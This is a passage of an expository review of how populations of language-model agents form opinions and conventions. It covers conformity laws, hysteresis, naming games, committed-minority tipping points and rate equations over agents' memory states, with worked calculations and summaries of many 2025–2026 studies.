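De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) took such measurements in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from renewable energy versus fossil fuels to cats versus dogs. Their main experiments used 50 agents, all running the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a shuffled list of the other agents' current opinions and replied with the opinion it supported. The prompt left out the agent's own opinion and all earlier steps.

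Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so m runs from −1 to 1. For almost every combination of model and opinions, the probability of choosing A closely followed

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The constant β measures conformity, and h measures the agent's bias towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent chooses A 60 percent of the time when the others are evenly split, and 83 percent of the time when 65 percent of them support A.

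If each agent updates once per unit of time on average, supporters of B move to A at rate P(m) and supporters of A move to B at rate 1 − P(m). The rate equation is

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

This is the equation for the Curie–Weiss model, the mean-field version of the Ising magnet that the ageing voters also resembled.

### When two outcomes are stable

In a steady state, m = tanh[β(m + h)]. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one with 99 percent of agents supporting A and the other with 96.5 percent supporting B. The third, with 60 percent supporting B, is unstable and separates the other two. If more than 60 percent start with B, the population moves close to consensus on B, even though every agent slightly prefers A.

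As the bias grows, the unstable state approaches the stable state on the disfavoured side, and eventually they merge and disappear. When they merge, the tanh curve touches the line m with a slope of exactly one. The curve's slope there is β(1 − m²), so m² = 1 − 1/β. Substituting this into the steady-state equation gives the condition for two stable outcomes, which also requires β > 1:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

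| Conformity β | Largest bias that allows two stable outcomes | How often an agent with this bias picks its preferred opinion at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 99.8% |

Strong conformity can therefore keep a population at an opinion that almost every agent would reject if the others were evenly split. By this condition, two outcomes were stable for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B and for about 30 percent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

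To test the condition, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 opinion pairs at random for each model and ran ten simulations of each pair, starting with 95 percent of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The predicted boundary separated the pairs for which the agents stayed on that side from those for which they moved to the preferred side. They show this in a plot but do not report the number of exceptions.

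In a finite population, the disfavoured state is long-lived but not permanent. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the master equation implies that a population of 20 agents near consensus on B takes an average of about 440 updates per agent to escape, and a population of 50 takes about 50,000.

### Hysteresis without individual memory

De Marzo and colleagues then added committed agents, which always support the same opinion. They began with 30 agents committed to B alongside the 50 ordinary ones, reduced this number to zero, and then added agents committed to A until there were 30. Afterwards they reversed the sequence. For a pair with two stable outcomes, the ordinary agents kept their majority opinion until the number of agents committed to the opposing opinion passed a tipping point. Over a range of committed-group sizes, the majority supported A or B depending on the direction of the sequence, an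 effect called hysteresis.

In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equations imply that tipping a population of 50 from A to B takes 15 agents committed to B, but tipping it back takes only six committed to A. Across models and opinion pairs, the average observed tipping points closely followed predictions made this way from the fitted β and h.

De Marzo and colleagues call this collective memory, but hysteresis is compatible with memoryless rates, so it is not evidence that agents remember. Two populations under the same pressure behave differently because their agents currently hold different opinions. Once m and the number of committed agents are known, earlier events do not help to predict what happens next. In contrast, two populations of ageing voters with the same 60 to 40 split moved in opposite directions. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures*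 (2011) shows that m is a Markov process in the Curie–Weiss model, even though the population can remain in the less favoured state for a long time.

A population that responds slowly also lags behind changing pressure, so a loop does not prove that there are two stable outcomes either. De Marzo and colleagues allowed 50 update steps after each change. If each step updates one agent, as in their other simulations, each agent updated only once on average, so lag may have widened the loop. A separate experiment gives stronger evidence of two stable outcomes. After 35 committed agents had joined a population of 50 and left again, the majority kept its new opinion. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, where the theory predicts only one stable outcome, even 225 committed agents caused no lasting change.

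Hysteresis can also occur when an agent's response depends on its own opinion. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured separate probabilities for adopting a claim and for continuing to believe it. In populations of 30 agents, consensus persisted after the removal of all committed agents. The model is still memoryless, because an agent's present belief is part of its state.

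Agents that respond too weakly to one another have no second stable outcome. Magistrali and Shani (2026) studied agents with short memories in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*. The fitted curve for the agents' average response had a slope of at most 0.904, just below the value of one needed for a second stable outcome. After the committed agents left, average behaviour returned towards its original level. This recovery is better evidence against a second stable outcome than the fitted curve is, because the uncertainty in the slope includes values above one.

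### Limits of the fitted law

The law's constants depend on the experimental setting. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that for most models, β fell as groups grew. Groups of more than about 30 Llama 3 70B agents no longer reached consensus in a reasonable time. In the 2026 experiments, which used three newer models and up to 500 agents, β stayed steady or rose slightly.

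In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) traces the decline to how well a model reads a long list. When Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt, the decline disappeared for GPT-4o. A modeller therefore cannot assume that constants measured with 50 agents apply to 5,000. De Marzo and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt could move some opinion pairs across the boundary between one stable outcome and two.

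Agents can agree without conforming to one another. In De Nobili (2026), *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, agents on a grid saw only their four neighbours' answers and chose "yes" or "no". Under a law of the same form, bias far outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three models, so the agents agreed mainly because they shared a preference.

When interactions are local, m may also contain too little information, as the total did for Banisch's two linked communities. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (2019) notes that m is not Markov on a random network.

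### Agents that keep a word list

In the naming game, each agent keeps a small record in the form of a word list. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) simulated up to 150 agents, whose lists started empty, in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*. At every step, a random speaker proposes a random word from its list to a random listener. If the speaker's list is empty, it first draws a word from a pool of 10,000.

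A language model receives the listener's list and the proposed word, and answers yes or no. If it answers yes, both agents delete all their other words. If it answers no, the listener adds the word unless the list already contains it. Unlike agents that remember past interactions, these agents keep no record of who proposed a word or when.

In the original game, a listener accepts a word if and only if the word is on its list. A language model can reject a word on the list or accept one that isn't, so De Nobili and colleagues measured two acceptance rates, π for words on the list and φ for words not on it. Both are probabilities per proposal, not per unit time. The original game has π = 1 and φ = 0.

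To find out when one word wins, suppose that only words A and B remain. Let x be the fraction of agents with only A, y the fraction with only B, and z the fraction with both. On average, A's lead, x − y, changes only when an agent with one word meets an agent with both, because meetings between A-only and B-only agents, or between two agents with both words, favour neither word on average.

Take an A-only agent meeting an agent with both words. If the A-only agent speaks, the other accepts A with probability π and drops B, which raises A's lead by one agent. If the A-only agent listens, it hears A half the time. It accepts with probability π, the speaker drops B, and the lead again rises by one. The other half of the time it hears B. With probability φ it accepts, both agents keep only B, and the lead falls by three. Otherwise it adds B to its list, and the lead falls by one. Adding these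 changes gives

π + ½π − ½[3φ + (1 − φ)] = ½(3π − 2φ − 1)

The same calculation for B-only agents leads to

d(x − y)/dt = ½z(3π − 2φ − 1)(x − y)

A small lead grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. If listeners accept everything, the expression is zero and neither word has an advantage, as in the voter model. If they never accept an unfamiliar word, π must exceed one third for the lead to grow. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues had already found this threshold for hesitant agents in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics*. Below the threshold, the two words coexist, and some agents keep both.

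### Three kinds of listener

De Nobili and colleagues tested three models at temperatures from 0.05 to 2.0. The temperature setting controls how random a model's replies are.

| Model | π, from lowest to highest temperature | φ | Type of listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.50 early in a run, then falling | Permissive |
| Mistral 7B | about 1.0 throughout | at most about 0.15 early on, then zero | Nearly deterministic |
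| Phi-3 14B | about 0.75 to 0.30 | at most about 0.05 | Conservative |

The ordering condition explains much of the behavior of Mistral and Llama. Mistral's rates are close to those of the original game, and temperature hardly affected how long Mistral took to reach consensus. Raising Llama's temperature lowers π and raises φ, and consensus took about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest.

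Phi-3's refusals may partly reflect the prompt, which asked whether to add the proposed word to the list. A model that took this literally would answer no if the word was already there. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that different wording could change the rates but did not test alternatives.

### Where constant rates fail

The theory treats π and φ as constants, but the measured rates drift during a run. For Llama at the highest temperature, π = 0.55 and φ = 0.50 make 3π − 2φ − 1 equal to −0.35, so no word should become more common. As φ falls towards zero, the value rises towards 0.65. A calculation that used only the late rates would not predict the slow start.

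This drift requires no memory beyond the lists. Even if each list had a fixed probability of leading to a yes, the average would change with the mix of lists, as it did with the mix of fast and slow agents in the opening example.

Phi-3 is harder to explain because its agents came closer to consensus at the temperature where the condition favours it less. At the lowest temperature, 3π − 2φ − 1 is about 1.25, which should favour consensus. Yet agents accumulated an average of about 34 words each, and the averages still showed no consensus after 175,000 steps. At the highest temperature, the value is about −0.1, but lists shrank to about one word within roughly 10,000 steps. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that a finite population can reach consensus slightly below the threshold. They attribute the stall at low temperature to the long lists, which leave many more words to eliminate.

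But a constant π of 0.75 cannot explain lists that long. About half of the 150 agents speak before they have heard anything, so a run begins with about 75 different words. If each agent's list held a random 34 of these, a proposed word would be on the listener's list 45 percent of the time, and listeners would accept about a third of all proposals. Each acceptance cuts the speaker's list to one word, and an agent hears about as many proposals as it makes, so lists would average at most about three words. For lists to stay at 34 words, listeners would have to reject about 97 percent of proposals.

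The published averages probably combine runs in which the agents agree on one word and then accept it almost every time with runs in which they have long lists and refuse almost everything. This would also reconcile the stall with De Nobili and colleagues' statement that consensus was reached at every temperature. It might also explain why they report about seven distinct words in the whole population at a time when agents averaged around 30 words each. A single run could not produce both figures unless lists contained repeats, but averaging the two quantities over runs in different ways could.

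### Making acceptance depend on the list

Each agent's word list is part of its state, and the listener's prompt contains nothing else from the listener's past. A model that tracked every list and used the right acceptance probability for each would therefore be memoryless. The two-rate theory leaves out any effect of the list on acceptance beyond whether it contains the proposed word. De Nobili and colleagues say that their rates average over list length and the identity of the words, but they do not measure acceptance separately for short and long lists.

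The most likely missing effect is that Phi-3 accepts familiar words less often when its list is long. This is an inference, but it would explain the stall. A few early refusals would lengthen the lists, longer lists would cause more refusals, and the population could become stuck. Another run with the same settings might avoid this by chance and reach consensus. The outcome would then depend on the population's history, as in the hysteresis experiment, even though the agents have no memory beyond their lists.

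A modeller could test this by giving the model lists of different lengths and recording how often it accepts words on the list and words not on it. The modeller could then put the results into equations that De Nobili and colleagues have already derived. Their full mean-field equation has a variable for every possible list, about 4 × 10^22 for 75 words. A simpler closure tracks only list length and needs 75 variables. It currently uses the same π and φ for every length, but the modeller could replace them with the values measured at each length. The closure treats all words alike, so it could help explain a stall but not predict which word wins.

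The length of the word list may not be enough to describe the agent's state. If acceptance depends on the particular words or their order, two lists of the same length can have different effects. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a word belonged to a set and found their performance unpredictable in every respect tested. Counting the order of the words as well makes the number of possible states far larger than 4 × 10^22.

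## How language-model agents with short memories form and change conventions

Language-model agents with a memory window have a record of whether each of their last few interactions succeeded, which agents with word lists lack. These agents play a version of the naming game in which two randomly paired players each pick a word at the same time. Both players gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. They get no reward for agreement across the whole population.

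The design comes from experiments with people. In *The spontaneous emergence of conventions* (2015), Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli had groups play a naming game in which no participant could see the whole group. A single convention emerged in groups where anyone could meet anyone, but not when people were arranged along a line of neighbours or in a random network with four partners each, as Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) recount in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*.

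Centola, Becker and colleagues then tested how many committed people it takes to overturn a convention, in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). The usual summary is that a minority succeeds once it reaches 25 percent of the group. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) places the transition between 21 and 25 percent.

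### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the people with language-model agents. Each population had 24 agents running the same model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Meta's Llama 2, 3 or 3.1. The "words" were ten letters of the alphabet.

Before each choice, the prompt listed the agent's last five interactions, with both players' letters, the points from each and the total. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The ten letters appeared in shuffled order every time, so agents could not coordinate by all picking the first one. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population.

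At first, agents rarely matched, because their memories were empty and they seldom met the same partner twice. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, and then one quickly took over. Populations running the three newer models had a shared convention by round 15, with round length scaled to population size, while those running Llama 2 took longer. The share of successful interactions rose much as it does in the original naming game. Consensus also formed in a population of 200 agents running Llama 3, and in tests where agents could choose from all 26 letters.

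### The same last move with different next moves

To measure how memory affects choices, Flint Ashery and colleagues limited the options to two letters, Q and M, and recorded what a Llama 3.1 agent chose after each likely sequence of early interactions. The agent repeated its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a single success and switched to its partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time after a single failure. So if two agents have each played M once, and one succeeded while the other failed, they will almost certainly choose different letters next. A rate equation for the number of agents playing M would give both the same chance of switching.

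Adding the latest interaction to the agent's state does not make the process memoryless either. Agents that have just played M and met a partner playing Q switch to Q 99.5 percent of the time if this is their only interaction. They switch 84 percent of the time if they also remember an earlier success with M, and 45 percent if they instead remember playing Q and meeting M. As in the tests described at the start, these comparisons hold the present fixed and vary the past. Hidden differences between agents cannot explain the result, because every agent runs the same model with the same prompt.

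### A shared preference among unbiased agents

With an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8 percent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. Yet all 40 populations settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, and they use the term "strong convention" for the letter that usually wins.

The table shows how the bias arises. Each row compares a history with its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. If the model treated the letters alike, the two numbers in each row would be equal.

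| Last two interactions | Chance of picking M when the latest partner used M | Chance of picking Q when the latest partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures, with a switch in between | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| A success, then a failure | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| A failure, then a success | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Two successes | 0.999 | 0.989 |

If these eight histories are equally common, agents pick M 56.3 percent of the time in their third interaction. Nearly four fifths of the excess over 50 percent comes from the first row. As more agents play M, more pairs match on M, and more memories fill with M. An agent tested alone with an empty memory never reaches the histories where the difference appears. Early choices can even be misleading, as Llama 3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q after one interaction, but Q later lost.

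Llama 3 provides the clearest evidence that the bias does not simply amplify an initial preference. With empty memories, its agents picked M slightly less than half the time, but M won all 40 runs. M also won 36 of 40 runs with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. If both letters were equally likely to win, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur about 8 percent of the time. The effect also depends on which pair of options the agents choose from. With Llama 3, X beat Y and "Alice" beat "Bob" in every run, but F beat J in only 24 of 40.

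For the other models, a test on single agents can miss a preference large enough to matter. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models agents that each hold a probability for every word. A speaker says a word drawn from its probabilities, and the listener's probabilities move a fraction α of the way towards that word. Even without any preference, a population tends towards agreement, because each word spoken makes the listener more likely to repeat it. Chance then determines the winner. If a small bias multiplies a speaker's odds of choosing one of two words by e^h, that word wins among N agents with a probability of about

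1/(1 + e^(−Nh/α))

When h = 0.01, an undecided agent says the favoured word 50.25 percent of the time, which is too close to an even split to detect reliably in 10,000 trials. With α = 0.2, that word would still win in 77 percent of populations of 24 agents. In Tanaka's tests with GPT-4o, either "dog" or "cat" could win in populations of 8 agents, but "cat" won consistently in populations of 800.

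These agents received no reward for matching, and the number of interactions they needed to agree grew roughly as N², where N is the population size, as in the voter model. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that larger populations needed about as many rounds as smaller ones, so the number of interactions grew only in proportion to N. The tendency to repeat successes and abandon failures probably explains the difference, because it favors common words, unlike random copying.

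That tendency seems to depend on how a model was trained. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 before its fine-tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. When the words were two random strings, this version repeated a successful word only 58 percent of the time and switched after a failure 44 percent of the time. It still favoured one string from the second interaction on, so this bias does not require fine-tuning.

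### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues next filled every agent's memory with successes on one letter and added agents committed to the other. They counted the convention as overturned if 95 percent of recent interactions succeeded on the new letter, within 30 rounds for most models.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
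|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

For the three Llama models, the strong convention took more committed agents to overturn. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, apparently because agents were more likely to switch away from Q than from M. In the measured choices, an agent tried M 1.1 percent of the time after two successes with Q, but tried Q only 0.1 percent of the time after two successes with M. When an agent tried M with a partner playing Q, the partner also failed, which could make that partner switch too.

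Only Claude's threshold is close to the human one. The models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five, played in a larger population, and had three runs per condition instead of ten. But these differences cannot explain the contrast between Llama 2 and Claude, which played under the same conditions.

A threshold also depends on how long the experimenter waits. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that adopt whichever of two conventions has been more common around them, now and over the last few steps. The committed agents could move around the network. In most set-ups, the new convention eventually spread to everyone, so they turned to predicting how long this would take. Some of the larger thresholds for language models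 might fall if the runs were longer.

Passaro and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they used measured choices from four models to simulate much larger populations. Overturning the strong convention took a larger committed minority in 34 of 44 comparisons, with four ties. In a network where a few agents had many partners, the median threshold was 3 percent when committed agents held the well-connected positions and 16 percent when they were placed at random.

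### Longer memories in sparse networks

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied how much agents remembered and whom they could meet. Sixteen agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash played with ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each agent had three possible partners. In four "decentralised" networks, short chains of partners linked any two agents. In four "centralised" networks, the chains were longer, and agents often belonged to tight clusters connected by a few agents. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for a total of 432 runs of 1,600 interactions each.

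| Interactions remembered | Final success rate, decentralised | Final success rate, centralised | Interactions to settle, decentralised | Interactions to settle, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.942 | 419 | 926 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.906 | 482 | 284 |
| 10 | 0.852 | 0.891 | 615 | 190 |

An agent plays once in every 8 interactions on average, so a memory of 10 reaches back about 80 interactions and a memory of 2 only 16. As with the puck-collecting robots, longer memories contain more outdated observations. In a decentralised network, agents using different letters keep meeting, and old observations delay agreement. Inside a cluster, an agent's partners mostly use the same letter, so a longer memory reinforces the local convention. Bridging agents saw conflicting letters and had lower success rates in all eight networks. This disadvantage was larger with memories of 5 or 10 than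 with a memory of 2.

A run can settle early without its agents agreeing, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert count a run as settled once the number of letters in use stays within half a letter of that run's final level. Longer memories left more letters in use in both kinds of network, and centralised networks kept more than decentralised ones. A run that ends with several letters needs a smaller drop to reach its final level, which makes early settling easier. However, the reversal between the two network types persisted when they changed the tolerance or scaled it to the final level. They measured final success over the last 50 interactions of fixed-length runs, so some populations with long memories might still have reached agreement later.

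Longer memories also slow agreement when any agent can meet any other. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the number of interactions needed for consensus grew as the memory length to a power between 0.6 and 0.9, so doubling the memory length increased the number of interactions by roughly 50 to 90 percent. Their agents started with memories full of competing words, so those with longer memories had more to overwrite.

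### Predicting choices with fictitious play

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested whether a simple rule could predict what the agents chose. In fictitious play, a player assumes that its next partner will use each option as often as recent partners did, and picks the best reply. If b is the share of remembered partners that used a letter, the expected number of points from playing it is

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

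The best reply is therefore the letter that partners used most often. The competing rule was a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent picks the letter with the highest average payoff in its remembered choices, counting letters it has not tried as zero.

Suppose an agent has played P five times, while its partners played J four times and P once. Fictitious play predicts that the agent will play J next, for an expected 70 points. Under reinforcement learning, P has averaged −20 points and the other nine letters tie at zero, so reinforcement learning predicts that the agent will drop P but not which letter it will play instead.

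Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared the rules by converting expected points into probabilities with a many-option version of the Q-learners' formula, fitting the amount of randomness in each run. Fictitious play gave the observed choices a higher probability than reinforcement learning did at every memory length, especially when agents remembered only two interactions. A looser measure counted a prediction as correct if the agent's choice was among the rule's top-rated letters. By this measure, both rules soon did far better than chance, even while several letters were still competing, and later they did about equally well. This measure favours reinforcement learning, because a nine-way tie for the top rating counts as correct whichever of the nine letters the agent chooses.

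Reinforcement learning and fictitious play can also be checked against the choices that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1. When an agent succeeds with Q and then fails with it, Q has averaged 25 points and M counts as zero, so reinforcement learning predicts Q, but the agents picked M 94 percent of the time. Fictitious play correctly predicts at least 95 percent of choices after one interaction, or after two in which both partners used the same letter.

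When the two partners used different letters, as in the first two rows of the table of histories, fictitious play predicts a tie, but the agents picked the latest partner's letter 77 percent of the time on average. The order of events therefore matters, while fictitious play uses only their counts. These two rows also account for 97 percent of the difference in how the agents treated M and Q. Fictitious play can thus explain why a population agrees, but it explains little about which letter the population settles on.

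Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave 240 of the recorded histories to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which made the same choice as Gemini 94 and 95 percent of the time. But a few histories where the models disagree can determine which letter wins or how easily a minority overturns it, so only full runs with each model would show whether their populations behave like Gemini's.

### Are the models repeating what they have read?

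Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that language models' training data probably includes descriptions of such experiments. They described the game to 14 models and asked what it resembled, what to do after a success and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the simulation code makes consensus trivial by discarding other words after a match.

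Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that all the models they asked assumed the game had only two players. If agents kept the first letter that worked, as the models recommend, different pairs would keep different letters and the population would never agree. Knowing the right strategy also wouldn't explain why agents abandon an established convention when a committed minority appears. Llama 3.1's measured choices also weaken the objection about the code, since the model often dropped a successful word when tested before fine-tuning.

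The dispute matters more for using these populations as substitutes for human groups than for predicting the agents themselves. Whether a model repeats a successful word because it recognises the game or for some other reason, its next choice depends on what is in its memory.

### Replications and newer models

Bin Tareaf ran a similar game with twelve open models, most of them much smaller than those of Flint Ashery and colleagues. Each population again had 24 agents, with ten names to choose from and a memory of five interactions. Ten of the models usually formed a convention. But all agents saw the names in the same order, and with five of the models, both agents chose the first name on the list in each of the first twenty interactions. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own order, these five models took 75 to 129 interactions to reach a convention, compared with a median of 2,076 in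 the original naming game. The agents' shared preference for certain names apparently explains much of this difference.

Small changes to the prompt could determine whether a convention formed. With the small model Phi-3, describing the agent's character in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of runs that reached a convention from 90 percent to zero. Llama 3.1 8B agents never formed a convention under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt described the agent as self-interested.

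Bin Tareaf could estimate a committed-minority threshold for seven of the models, and none fell within the human range of 21 to 25 percent. Two populations tipped at 20 percent and five needed at least 30. For two other models, even 40 percent was not enough. The two lowest values may not differ from the human range, because 20 percent of 24 agents is not a whole number, and the closest possible minorities are four agents (17 percent) and five (21 percent).

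Minegishi and colleagues used the newest models of any of these experiments, from seven families including GPT-5 and Claude 5. They mixed a large, a medium and a small model from the same family in populations of 24. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and its memory started with 20 copies of a meaningless label assigned to its model. The prompt offered no reward for agreeing. In every family, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When only two models competed, the larger one won 81 percent of runs for Claude 5 and 67 percent for GPT-5. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25 percent of runs, so none had a clear advantage.

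Minegishi and colleagues estimated how strongly each model in the open-weight families favours the most common label in its memory, and found that larger models favour it more. The larger models change their choices less when they encounter other labels, so their own label has more time to spread. Two agents with identical memories may therefore behave differently if they run different models. To predict a mixed population, a modeller has to measure a separate policy for each model and record which model each agent runs.

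## A rate equation over the contents of agents' memories

State augmentation suits agents with short memory windows, because an agent's prompt contains everything in its past that can affect its next choice. Treating the full contents of the window as the agent's state, called its memory state, makes the process memoryless again. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tried this with a two-word version of the convention game.

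A and B stand for the two words. Each interaction adds one of four entries to an agent's record: AA, AB, BA or BB, where the first letter is the word the agent said and the second is the word it heard. An agent remembers up to five interactions, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 full records and 341 shorter ones, including the empty record, for a total of 1,365 memory states. The prompt also lists the agent's points for the remembered interactions, but these follow from the words and need no extra variable.

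Some agents see more than their memory window. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's example prompt, for instance, includes a running score for the whole game. Two agents with identical windows can see different scores, so the modeller would have to add the score to the state unless it doesn't affect the agents' choices.

### Reading choice probabilities from the model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a score for every token it could write next. Flint and colleagues asked for the chosen word first and the reason afterwards, in a fixed format, so they knew where the word would appear. For each memory state, they took the scores w_A and w_B at that position and ignored all other tokens. The probability that an agent in that state says A is then

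q = 1/(1 + e^(−(w_A − w_B)/T))

where T is the temperature, which they set to 0.5. This is the Q-learners' formula with scores in place of learned values and β = 1/T. If A's score is higher by 1, the agent says A 88 percent of the time.

Sampling 1,000 replies for each of the 1,365 states would take about 1.4 million replies and still leave standard errors of up to 1.6 percentage points. Reading the scores avoids this error. The stored probabilities also include the effects of the model's mistakes, such as miscounting how often a word occurs in its record. But reading the scores works only if the reply starts with the answer. If the model reasons before choosing, its choice depends on reasoning that it generates partly at random, so the modeller would have to sample many replies.

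Flint and colleagues stored policies for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used eleven word pairs likely to reveal bias, such as "he" and "she" or "old" and "young".

### The equation and one transition

Let x_k be the fraction of agents in memory state k. The rate equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

where one unit of time is one interaction per agent on average. The first term removes agents from state k when they interact, because every interaction changes the record. The double sum adds the agents that arrive. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability x_i·x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent's record then becomes k. An agent that remembers only AA and adds another AA stays in the same state, so its departure and arrival cancel.

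An agent with a memory of one interaction has five possible states: the empty record, AA, AB, BA and BB. Suppose an agent says A with probability 1 after AA, 0.1 after AB, 0.8 after BA and 0 after BB. The table shows what can happen to an agent in state AB when it meets one in state BA.

| First agent says | Second agent says | Probability | First agent's new record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | AA |
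| A | B | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | AB |
| B | A | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | BA |
| B | B | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | BB |

So P_BA(AB, BA) is 0.72. If each of the two states holds a tenth of the population, these meetings contribute 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.0072 to the rate of change of x_BA. With a longer memory, the agent adds the new entry to the end of its record and, if the record is full, drops the oldest.

A partner's record affects an agent only through the word the partner says. The sum over j therefore reduces to a single number, the share s of all spoken words that are A. With a memory of one, the equations become even simpler once every agent has interacted. If q(AB) and q(BA) are the probabilities of saying A after AB and BA, and agents always repeat a success, then

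ds/dt = [q(AB) + q(BA) − 1]·s(1 − s)

This is the replicator equation again. In the example, the bracketed term is −0.1, so B takes over. If agents treated the two words alike, the term would be zero and neither word would tend to gain, as in the voter model. So when agents remember only one interaction, repeating successes and abandoning failures is not enough to favour the more common word.

A longer memory can favour the more common word. Suppose agents remember three interactions and say whichever word they heard most often. If 60 percent of spoken words are A, 65 percent of these agents will hear A at least twice and say it next, so A's lead grows.

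### Stable and unstable conventions

Consensus on A is a steady state if agents that remember only A always say A. It is stable if a few agents with other records, or dissenters, die out. In the one-interaction example, suppose that almost everyone is in state AA. When a dissenter says B to an agent in AA, the dissenter ends up in BA and its partner in AB, which makes two dissenters. When it says A, both agents end up in AA. Dissenters in AB say B with probability 0.9 and those in BA with probability 0.2. New dissenters are split equally between the two states, so each dissenter leaves an average of 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 in its place, and their number grows at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time.

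Around consensus on B, the same calculation gives 0.9, so dissent shrinks at a rate of 0.1. With a memory of one, these two rates are always equal and opposite, so the two conventions cannot both be stable. Longer memories allow two stable conventions, or none.

Flint and colleagues calculated the growth rates for all 44 combinations of model and word pair. Both conventions were stable in 32, including every word pair tested with GPT-4o or Phi-4. In another eight, one convention was stable and the other clearly unstable. When both are stable, the outcome depends on where the population starts. If all agents start with empty records, the rate equation follows a single path and predicts that the strong convention wins.

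### Tests of the policies and the equation

The stored policies have to match the model's actual choices. Flint and colleagues tested this for Phi-4 agents choosing between "his" and "her" by generating 1,000 replies for each of the 64 records of exactly three interactions. The replies differed from the stored probabilities at the 5 percent significance level for four records, and about three such differences would be expected by chance.

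They also compared whole populations of various sizes for three combinations of model and word pair. Each word won a similar share of runs whether agents used stored probabilities or called the model for every choice. This test could have missed moderate differences, because it included only 50 direct runs at each size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama. The standard error of a share can reach 7 percentage points with 50 runs and 11 with 20.

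The rate equation should become accurate as the population grows. In one example from the published version of the paper (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents with no initial preference chose between "White" and "African". "African" won 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The critical population size is the size above which every run that reaches consensus ends with the same word. It ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". These sizes are approximate, because even 1,000 runs with the same winner cannot rule out a 0.3 percent chance of the other word winning.

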